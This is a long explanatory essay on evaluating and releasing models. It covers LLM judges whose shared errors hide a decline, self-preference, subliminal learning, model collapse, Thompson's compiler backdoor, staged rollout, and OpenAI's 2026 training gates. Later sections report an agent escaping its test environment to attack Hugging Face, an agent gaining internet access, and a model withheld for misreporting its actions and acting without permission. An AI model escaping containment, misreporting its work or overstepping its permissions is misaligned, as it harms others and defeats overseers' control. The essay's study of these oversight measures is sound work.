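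Models also write and select test questions. A model is unlikely to write questions about dangers it has no information about. Selecting questions that a model fails can also exaggerate later progress, because a model that fails almost every question can hardly score lower, and almost any change looks like an improvement. Schröder built an exam of 889 questions about what short programs print, keeping only questions that the base model had failed in all four attempts. After one round of training, the new models answered about 116 of them on average, compared with 12 for the base model under the final test settings. On an exam of fresh questions not selected this way, the same round added only 0.4 points.

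The same project shows how easy a model's own questions can be. The base model wrote 300 of the 400 questions in each development set, and a simple generator wrote the rest. After three rounds, accuracy averaged 67% on these sets but was 16.7% on the fresh exam.

A deployed model can also alter the records that people later treat as the truth. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a medical example of distorted records. One model, trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma had done better than average because doctors considered them vulnerable and usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to pick out low-risk patients could have withdrawn the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

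A classifier's decisions can also shape the records, as the doctors' decisions did in that case. Suppose 200 urgent messages reach the clinic in a week and the classifier misses 14 of them, or 7%. The nurses skim the unflagged messages and record 7 of the 14 as routine. The records now contain 193 urgent messages, of which the classifier missed 7, so its miss rate appears to be 3.6%. The other 7 go into the training data with the wrong label.

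Good decisions also distort the records. If the clinic counted a message as urgent only when the patient was later hospitalized, and a nurse responded to the classifier's flag by calling in time to prevent an admission, the flag would look like a false alarm.

### How shared errors hide a decline

Suppose a classifier gives wrong answers to a share $e$ of messages. The judge would make the same mistake on a share $s$ of those wrong answers. It detects a share $a$ of the errors it wouldn't make itself and a smaller share $b$ of the ones it would. If the judge never marks a correct answer as wrong, the error rate it reports is

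$$e\,[(1-s)\,a + s\,b].$$

Take $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, and compare two classifiers:

| | Earlier classifier | Later classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate ($e$) | 10% | 14% |
| Share of errors the judge would also make ($s$) | 30% | 80% |
| Share of errors the judge detects | 69% | 34% |
| Reported error rate | 6.9% | 4.8% |

The later classifier makes 40% more mistakes, but its reported error rate is almost a third lower, so a promotion rule that relied on this judge would approve it as an improvement. With 80% of errors shared, the true error rate would have to reach about 20% before the reported error rate returned to 6.9%.

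The reported rate depends on both $e$ and $s$, so it doesn't determine the true rate on its own. A reported 4.8% means a true rate of 5.3% if the judge shares none of the classifier's errors, and 24% if it shares all of them.

$s$ can rise even as the classifier improves. Suppose the earlier classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 messages. The judge finds 63 of the 70 independent errors and 6 of the 30 shared ones, and engineers fix all of these. Of the 31 errors that remain, 24 (77%) are shared. If the judge gives the same verdicts as before, it now reports no errors. Engineers who keep fixing whatever a judge finds will end up with a model whose remaining errors are the ones the judge misses.

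The clinic can estimate $s$ from its gold set, whose labels come from clinicians. The incumbent misreads 200 of the 2,000 gold messages. If the language model also misreads 60 of those, $s$ is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Two models that were each wrong on a random 10% of messages would share only about 20 errors. The clinic has to repeat this estimate for each candidate because $s$ may change, and the table shows the effect of missing that change.

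### Judges that prefer their own work

Researchers first noticed the problem in models that scored their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries. They presented each pair in both orders because the choice often depended on which summary came first. The rates at which two judges preferred their own summaries over each other's added up to more than 100%. If the judges had agreed about quality, the rates would have added up to exactly 100%.

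The three models, all now old, could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy, and training on 500 articles raised the other two above 90%. Models that recognised their own work better also preferred it more strongly. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the labels identifying each summary's author. Panickssery and colleagues regard this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

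A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate preference from the harmful kind and finds that much of the preference in capable models is legitimate. Harmful preference persists mainly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Stronger models get fewer questions wrong, but when they do, they favor their own answers more. In the formula, a better judge has a lower error rate of its own, but its $b$ may also be lower. Having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful preference.

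The clinic's language model, though, wrote the labels the classifier learned from, not the classifier's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The judges then compared how the students answered two standard sets of questions.

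To measure bias, Li and colleagues compared the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average it got from the two teachers in the comparison. If its own teacher gave it 62% of the wins and the other teacher gave it 38%, the score would be 24%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was close to that. It fell as the relationship between teacher and judge became more distant:

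| Relationship between the teacher and the judge | Bias score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

Most of the bias therefore remained after an extra generation. This matters for the clinic because an earlier model is in the lineage of both the classifier and the judge. The main exception was the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, where the score was close to zero. Those judges may still have been biased, because the score compares two judges and can't detect a bias they share.

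The teachers mostly couldn't tell which answers came from their own students. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing, so hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students had picked up recognisable habits of style and format. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style lowered one bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%, which fits this explanation.

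The bias was weaker for mathematics, where a question has one definite answer, and stronger for writing and programming. It was also much stronger in students that copied a teacher's answers (23.6%) than in students that learned from the teacher's choices between two answers (5.2%). Urgency at the clinic probably lies between mathematics and style, since clinicians agree on most messages but not all.

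### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two studies of large numbers of models suggest that using a judge from another company helps with this problem less than one would hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also for more accurate models, whatever their origin. One pair from different companies agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated connection.

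Some of this agreement may come from faults in the questions. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are scored as making the same mistake. Recent audits have found many faults in benchmarks, but such faults probably don't explain all of a gap of nearly 30 points.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated models stronger than itself because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. In a pipeline, an old judge can therefore block a better model as well as approve a worse one.

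Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity more carefully. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. It also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in open form. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple choice (51% versus 41%).

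Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's score was 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, because good models tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues don't know how to do.

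They also compared 130 models within bands of similar accuracy, counting only pairs from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, $s$ will tend to rise as models improve, even across developers.

Labels from a similar model are also less useful for training. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from the weaker model's. The clinic therefore has two reasons to get some of its labels from an unrelated model or from people.

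### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits unrelated to the content of its training data, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the lists. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

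van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently and extended it. Each student learned from 10,000 lists, and a control student learned from lists written by a teacher with no special instructions. The most striking result involved politicians. After learning from the numbers of a Qwen teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Lists of chess moves had a similar but weaker effect.

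Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell one such teacher's lists from the control lists, and it did barely better than chance.

The effect varies by model and by animal. It was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some animals became less popular after training on numbers generated by a model that preferred them. Results for ordinary prose are also mixed. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), student models trained on accurate paraphrases of unrelated text strongly picked up only two of five animal preferences.

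In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Transmission was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

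The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% afterwards when training and testing used the same system prompt. When the test used a different prompt, the figure never exceeded 20%.

The two studies are compatible, since van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA. But Nief and colleagues could examine only models with public parameters, and the original study found its most consistent effects through OpenAI's training service, which doesn't disclose its method.

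This looks like a smaller risk for the clinic than ordinary shared mistakes, but the clinic shouldn't assume that harmless-looking labels are harmless. LoRA is popular because it needs little compute, and the clinic's classifier might well start from the same base model as the one that labels its data. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected that giving the teacher less room to encode information would weaken the effect, but one-digit numbers transmitted preferences more strongly than three-digit ones. None of these studies tested yes-or-no labels.

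### Training on a model's own output

Some pipelines use models to write the training examples as well as the labels. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about this. It describes model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and rare cases gradually disappear.

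Suppose one real message in 1,000 describes a rare drug reaction, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 artificial messages. The chance that none of them mentions the reaction is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model is trained only on those messages, it will have no examples of the reaction and is unlikely to write about it, so later generations probably won't have any examples either.

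The main counterargument is that developers can keep the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse doesn't occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original real data instead of replacing it. The drug reaction would then stay in the training set, although its share of the data would shrink.

Later work qualifies this reply. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites results showing that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* treats collapse as error that grows without limit, so a model that got somewhat worse and then stabilised would not count as collapsed, though the decline would still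 matter to the clinic's patients.

Filtering synthetic data can help, depending on who does it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that filtering does harm when an organisation checks synthetic data only against its own narrow collection, because the filter removes the variety that later models need. A language model that filters its successor's data could easily remove that variety too.

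The clinic trains on real messages, so model collapse in the usual sense isn't its main problem. But the labels come partly from a model, and the training data covers only the past 12 months, so new labels steadily replace old ones. Keeping the real nosebleed messages won't help if their labels are still wrong. The clinic should keep the clinicians' labels for longer, at least for rare emergencies.

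### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Four remedies are available, and they deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a random sample | Measures all of the classifier's errors, shared or not | Mistakes that people also make; very rare failures | About 17 hours for 500 messages, if two clinicians spend a minute on each |
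| Executable checks | Replace a model's opinion with a result from running code | Anything that code can't decide; weak tests | Cheap to run, but somebody has to write good tests |
| A judge of different lineage | Lowers the share of errors that classifier and judge have in common | Mistakes that most models make | A second supplier, and a new comparison with human labels |
| A frozen judge | Ensures that a change in scores doesn't come from a change in the judge | All of its original errors | Almost nothing at first, but it becomes outdated |

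Schröder's project is a good example of executable checks. The model wrote short programs, and an interpreter (software that runs code) determined what each one printed. Training used the interpreter's results, so the model's errors about a program's output couldn't become labels. A separate program, the examiner, held the exam, ran the models on it and returned only signed totals. This protected the exam from the model, but not from the people who operated both programs. The same training loop brought no gain on larger programming tasks. The clinic can't use an interpreter to check whether a headache is urgent.

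Suppose the judge is a new language model of different lineage that shares only 40% of the later classifier's errors instead of 80%. With the same detection rates, the measured error rate would be 8.7%, which is much better than 4.8% but still well below the true 14%.

A panel of judges can catch fewer errors than expected for the same reason. If three judges each miss 80% of a certain kind of error, all three will miss about half of those errors when their misses are independent, but 80% when they share the same blind spot. The clinic also needs to know each judge's lineage, which suppliers often don't disclose.

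A frozen judge is useful for comparing scores over time, but it doesn't stop shared errors from increasing. The judge in the earlier table had the same detection rates for both classifiers, just as a frozen one would. Its scores still showed an improvement when the second classifier was worse, because more of that classifier's errors were of the kind the judge was poor at detecting.

Telling a judge to be fair seems to do little. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had also judged. Without a remedy, GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured the student's rival. This gap was 18.3 points with a prompt about the bias, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 15.6 when the judge reasoned first. The paraphrasing result conflicts with their earlier success in removing style, so that method is not yet reliable. Adjusting the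 judge's scores using a held-out set worked best, reducing the gap to 7.3 points. A correction based on human judgements works on the same principle.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Suppose the judge has scored 20,000 of the later classifier's answers and marked 4.8% of them as errors. The clinic draws 500 of these messages at random, and clinicians label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find 70 errors (14%), whereas the judge marked only 24 (4.8%) in the same sample. The judge's estimate for the sample was therefore 9.2 percentage points too low, and adding this difference to its overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 14%.

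The correction comes from a sample, so it has its own margin of error. If the judge missed $m$ errors and raised $f$ false alarms among $n$ messages, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{m+f}{n} - \left(\frac{m-f}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

With 46 missed errors and no false alarms, the sampling error is about 2.5 points. The judge's overall rate also has a sampling error, but with 20,000 messages it is too small to matter. The true error rate is probably between 11.5% and 16.5%, far above the judge's 4.8%.

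The clinicians' 500 labels would have given an estimate of 14% even without the judge, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. Adding the judge's 20,000 verdicts narrowed the margin to 2.5 points, which the clinic could also have achieved by labelling about 200 more messages. A judge that caught 90% of errors would have narrowed it to about 1.1 points, the same reduction as labelling about 3,100 more messages.

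The sample also shows whether the judge is worth using. If the judge had raised 10 false alarms and missed 56 errors, its total would still be 24, but the margin would be 3.1 points, and the clinic would do slightly better to use the clinicians' labels alone.

A correction applies only to the classifier and judge the clinic measured it for. For the earlier classifier, the judge's estimate of the error rate was 3.1 points too low. If the clinic had reused that correction for the later classifier, it would have estimated an error rate of 7.9% and still concluded that the classifier had improved. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to calibrate each pair of model and judge on data with known answers.

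Labeling a new sample for every candidate would take 26,000 labels a year, which the clinic can't afford. The clinic could limit the judge to tests that don't decide promotion, and label a new sample whenever the base model, the judge or the source of labels changes. It should also label one occasionally when none of these has changed, because $s$ can rise slowly during ordinary retraining.

Even 500 labels give only a rough comparison of two classifiers. If the clinic used a separate sample of 500 messages for each, it would find about 10% errors for the earlier classifier and 14% for the later one, a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of 4 points. The labels are enough to show that the judge is wrong, but they barely show that the later classifier is worse. Running both classifiers on the same 500 messages would usually make the comparison more precise.

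### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a similar problem decades ago. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into machine code, which computers run. Compilers are programs too, so developers often use one version to translate the next.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how somebody could hide an attack in a compiler. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it translates the system's login program. A second change makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to the translation. The attacker translates the changed source code once, then deletes the changes from it. Anyone who reads the source code afterwards will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler made with the altered one will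 contain the attack.

A language model that labels its successor's training data resembles this compiler. A fault can pass from one model to the next through the labels, even when an engineer has read all of the training code and found nothing wrong.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling. It needs an unrelated second compiler.

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code says, though its machine code will look different.
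2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden attack and was compiled from its own source code by itself, it will be identical to the result of the second step. A difference means that the suspect compiler contains something that didn't come from its source code, or that another condition of the test has failed. The unrelated compiler can be slow or inefficient, as long as it translates correctly and doesn't contain the same attack.

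The method doesn't transfer well to models. Source code determines exactly what a compiler should do, but nothing determines how a classifier should answer every message. Two training runs with different labels will produce different classifiers even if both sets of labels are good, so a difference between them is little evidence of a fault. The clinic could repeat a training run from the recorded data, code and seed, and check that it gets the same model file. This would confirm that the records are accurate, but wrong labels would produce the same wrong classifier both times.

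The assumption of independence is also weaker for language models than for compilers. Two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same deliberate attack by coincidence, so a match between them is strong evidence. Kim and colleagues found that unrelated language models make the same mistakes quite often, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence.

The clinic can still use a looser version of the idea by training a second classifier on labels from an unrelated source, running both on 2,000 new messages, and having clinicians read the ones on which they disagree. It should first check how often two classifiers trained on the same labels with different seeds disagree, since that much disagreement is normal. Suppose each classifier misreads 200 messages, including 120 that both misread. The clinicians then read 160 messages instead of 2,000 and find 80 errors by each classifier,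 but they never see the 120 messages that both got wrong.

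## Releasing in stages and stopping a training run

A candidate classifier that passes the clinic's gate has been tested only on stored messages, and no nurse has worked with it. The clinic can learn more by releasing the classifier in stages, as long as it can quickly reverse the release.

### Shadow running, limited release and full release

In shadow running, the candidate receives every live message and the software logs its answers, but the nurses see only the incumbent's. This lets the engineers find faults in the live inputs without any risk from the candidate. If the web form sent only subject lines, for example, the candidate would flag far fewer messages than its gold-set results suggest. The engineers can also check whether the candidate still responds within 200 milliseconds on a busy Monday morning. Clinicians can read the new messages on which the two classifiers disagree, which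 would be 40 a week if the disagreement rate is 4%, as in the earlier comparison.

Nobody acts on a shadow answer, so shadow running can't show how people respond. Suppose the candidate flags 300 messages a week as urgent and the incumbent flags 200. If the candidate were released, nurses might start to skim all their urgent messages because of the extra 100, and you couldn't learn that from the shadow log. The problem is worse for agents. If a shadow agent would have emailed a patient, there is no reply, so nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

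In a limited release, the candidate is used on real cases for a small group, such as a tenth of the clinic's patients. The software should assign patients at random and keep each one with the same classifier, so that a follow-up message isn't treated differently from the first. The clinic can then see whether nurses trust the new flags too much or too little. It still has to choose what to measure, because a candidate can do well in a limited trial for the wrong reasons, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did when users liked it.

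Some effects appear only after full release. Patients might discover that the word "chest" gets them a quick phone call and start using it for sore throats. This knowledge spreads slowly when only a tenth of patients could benefit from it. Full release also brings in enough messages to reveal rare errors, though that can take a surprisingly large number of them.

### How long a rare error takes to notice

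Take a larger service that gets 1,000 messages a day and makes a severe error on 0.1% of them. Its operators want to know if a new classifier has doubled that rate to 0.2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With $p_0 = 0.001$ and $p_1 = 0.002$, the number of messages they need is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left[1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 8{,}000,$$

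or about eight days of traffic. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Over eight days the operators would expect 8 severe errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If they raise the alarm at 13, the exact figures are a 6% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detection.

This assumes that they know the old rate and that the messages haven't become harder. Comparing two classifiers over the same period removes the second assumption but takes longer:

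| Arrangement | Days needed |
|---|---|
| Full release, compared with a known rate of 0.1% | 8 |
| Release to 10% of patients, compared with the same known rate | 80 |
| Half the patients on each classifier, compared with each other | 37 |
| Shadow running, with both classifiers answering every message | 7 to 19, depending on how many errors they share |

Shadow running also lets clinicians read only the disagreements, because the comparison is paired. In the other arrangements, somebody has to read every message or wait for the harm to become obvious.

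A limited release does little to protect patients from a small rise in rare errors. Detecting a doubling in the rate of severe errors takes about 8,000 messages, which arrive in 8 days under full release and 80 days under a 10% release. In both cases, about eight extra patients suffer a severe error before the change is detected. Limited release helps much more with large faults. If a broken update mishandles 5% of messages and a daily check catches it, full release harms about 50 patients and a 10% release harms about five.

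The invented clinic gets only 1,000 messages a week, so the same test would take eight weeks. The pipeline replaces the classifier every week, so the clinic can't establish the rate of rare errors for any single classifier. It can add up the severe errors from all the classifiers to measure the pipeline as a whole. If the total rises, the engineers won't know which week's model was at fault, but they will know to stop releasing new ones until they find out.

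### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means returning to a version that worked. A classifier's answers depend on its model file, its settings, and the code that prepares its inputs, so a rollback may need to restore all three.

Suppose the clinic's old classifier flags a message when its score is above 0.3, and the new one when it is above 0.6. The new classifier also takes the patient's age divided by 100, while the old one takes it in years. If an engineer restores only the model file, the old classifier receives a 70-year-old's age as 0.7 and scores every patient as a baby. If she also restores the data transformation but leaves the threshold at 0.6, the classifier might flag 310 of the 400 urgent gold messages instead of its usual 372. In both cases she has installed a combination that nobody has tested, while everyone believes the problem is over.

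The clinic should therefore package the model, the transformations and the settings as one release with one digest, and restore them together. It should also practise restoring old releases so that it can discover problems before an emergency. For instance, a redesigned web form may no longer supply a field that the old version needs.

Rollback doesn't undo what the bad version did. The restored classifier should reprocess the messages that arrived while that version was running, because some urgent ones may still be waiting. The engineers also have to mark the labels from that period, or the next training run will use them.

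### Gates before and during training

The clinic's classifier can't hurt anyone until the clinic uses it, but a frontier language model can do harm earlier because it may run code and use tools while developers are still training and testing it. A gate that operates only at release is too late to prevent that harm. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

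OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out an earlier gate. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security controls during development. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve, OpenAI must "halt further development". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

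The halt at the Critical level ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. OpenAI's framework is also organised around what a model can do, but an agent that ignores its instructions can cause trouble well below the Critical level.

### OpenAI's training guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses that second problem. OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

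Press summaries give the procedure in more detail. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes most of these steps:

1. The team responsible for a run writes the safety argument. It covers how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the environment will contain the model and how monitoring will detect problems.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
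3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run alone.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.
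5. The software stores transcripts of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. The Indian Express mentions write-once storage as an example.
6. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause in the training itself, and the company publishes its findings.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove the effects.

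The vetoes follow the block-only principle that seemed best for the clinic, since no leader can push through a run that another has rejected. But the three reviewers are less independent than their number suggests, because they rely on one document and can all miss a danger that it omits. The dissenting report is probably the more valuable of the two ideas, because it gives the reviewers an account other than the training team's own. It would be stronger if its author didn't belong to that team.

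The automatic pause stops a run if nobody acknowledges an alert. The rules OpenAI described in August relied on staff, who were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says that this applied to likely violations of critical security boundaries. A tired engineer could miss that deadline, and the run would continue. The automatic pause also has a weakness, because a person can acknowledge an alert in two seconds without resolving it. The two rules therefore work best together, with the software pausing the run if nobody responds and staff pausing it if they respond but can't explain the alert.

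Tracing depends on lineage records and is harder for some uses than others. Suppose the clinic discovers in June that one version of its language model has been labeling nosebleeds as routine since March. If the records show which version produced each label, the engineers can find the affected labels, have clinicians correct them and retrain. A faulty grader's effects are harder to remove because its scores have already changed the parameters of the model it graded, and the developer can't simply subtract those changes. The developer has to return to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before the grader was introduced. If a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the faulty grader joined at step 6,200, the developer has to repeat everything after step 6,000. If the damaged model has meanwhile generated training data for a third model, the developer has to return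 that model to an earlier checkpoint too.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thinks that fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of its current practice, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. He wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a developer that counts only successful attempts will record no incidents until its safeguards fail.

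### Three stages with a review between them

The September guidelines stop where training stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the whole path to release in three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments with no live internet access. It can't yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
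- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work.
- **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company get access.

A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The reviewers consider whether its safeguards are sufficient for what it can do and what it can access. A model that was safe enough in a sealed environment may not be safe enough when it has more access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees may give an internally deployed model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code.

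Release gates usually don't cover the middle stage, internal use, even though a developer's own staff are among the first to rely on a new model and some use it to build the next one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document for complying with American and European law, covers models it has deployed externally, but internal use only in some cases. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an essay of 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), writes that the company had already introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use of its Astra model.

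OpenAI is less definite about who carries out the reviews. It says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, which allows for decisions that neither body examines. It also gives no pass marks, so an outsider can't tell how bad a result must be to hold a model back.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop work, called Control Room. The company's *Safety* news page dates the announcement to 9 November. IT之家 reports that the system can stop a research job's model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team having built its own off switch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached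 the internet. When a person has to give the instruction, the 35 seconds doesn't include the time taken to decide, so the faster switch would make little difference if that decision took half an hour.

### Whether the gates held in 2026

OpenAI stopped or withheld something four times between August and October 2026, which gives some evidence about whether it enforces its gates when stopping is expensive.

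| When | What stopped | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. | Some work met the requirements, but much was still paused on 18 August. |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra | Training resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. |
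| September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An agent in training had gained limited internet access. | The halt lasted 11 days. |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November. |

The first case is the best evidence that a capability threshold can constrain a developer before a model has done the damage in question. Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, reports that OpenAI acted because it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The company counted uncertainty against the model, just as the clinic treats a missing result as a failure.

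OpenAI still let Astra work continue where it met the stricter controls, so the threshold didn't stop all development. It is hard to say whether this complied with the framework, because the 2025 version contained no detailed standard for the Critical level, only the instruction to halt until one existed. A company that writes the standard during the pause can choose one it can meet. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of its largest run to 28 August, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the threshold delayed the work by weeks. That may have been long enough, but OpenAI had published no restart condition beforehand that others could check. It had said only that it would gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding.

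Help Net Security reports that these pauses brought large engineering costs and research delays, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI could have chosen less burdensome measures if it had only wanted to look careful. But the August training pause and the September halt both came after an agent had escaped, so they are stronger evidence that OpenAI reacts to incidents than that its reviews would have prevented them.

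The GPT-6.1 Astra case is closer to an ordinary promotion decision. The model was separate from those in the September halt, although some coverage treated the two events as one. Zvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had got worse in two ways: it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In the clinic's terms, the candidate failed a comparison with the incumbent. In line with the block-only rule, OpenAI kept the existing model in use. It hoped to train the same base model again and build later versions from it.

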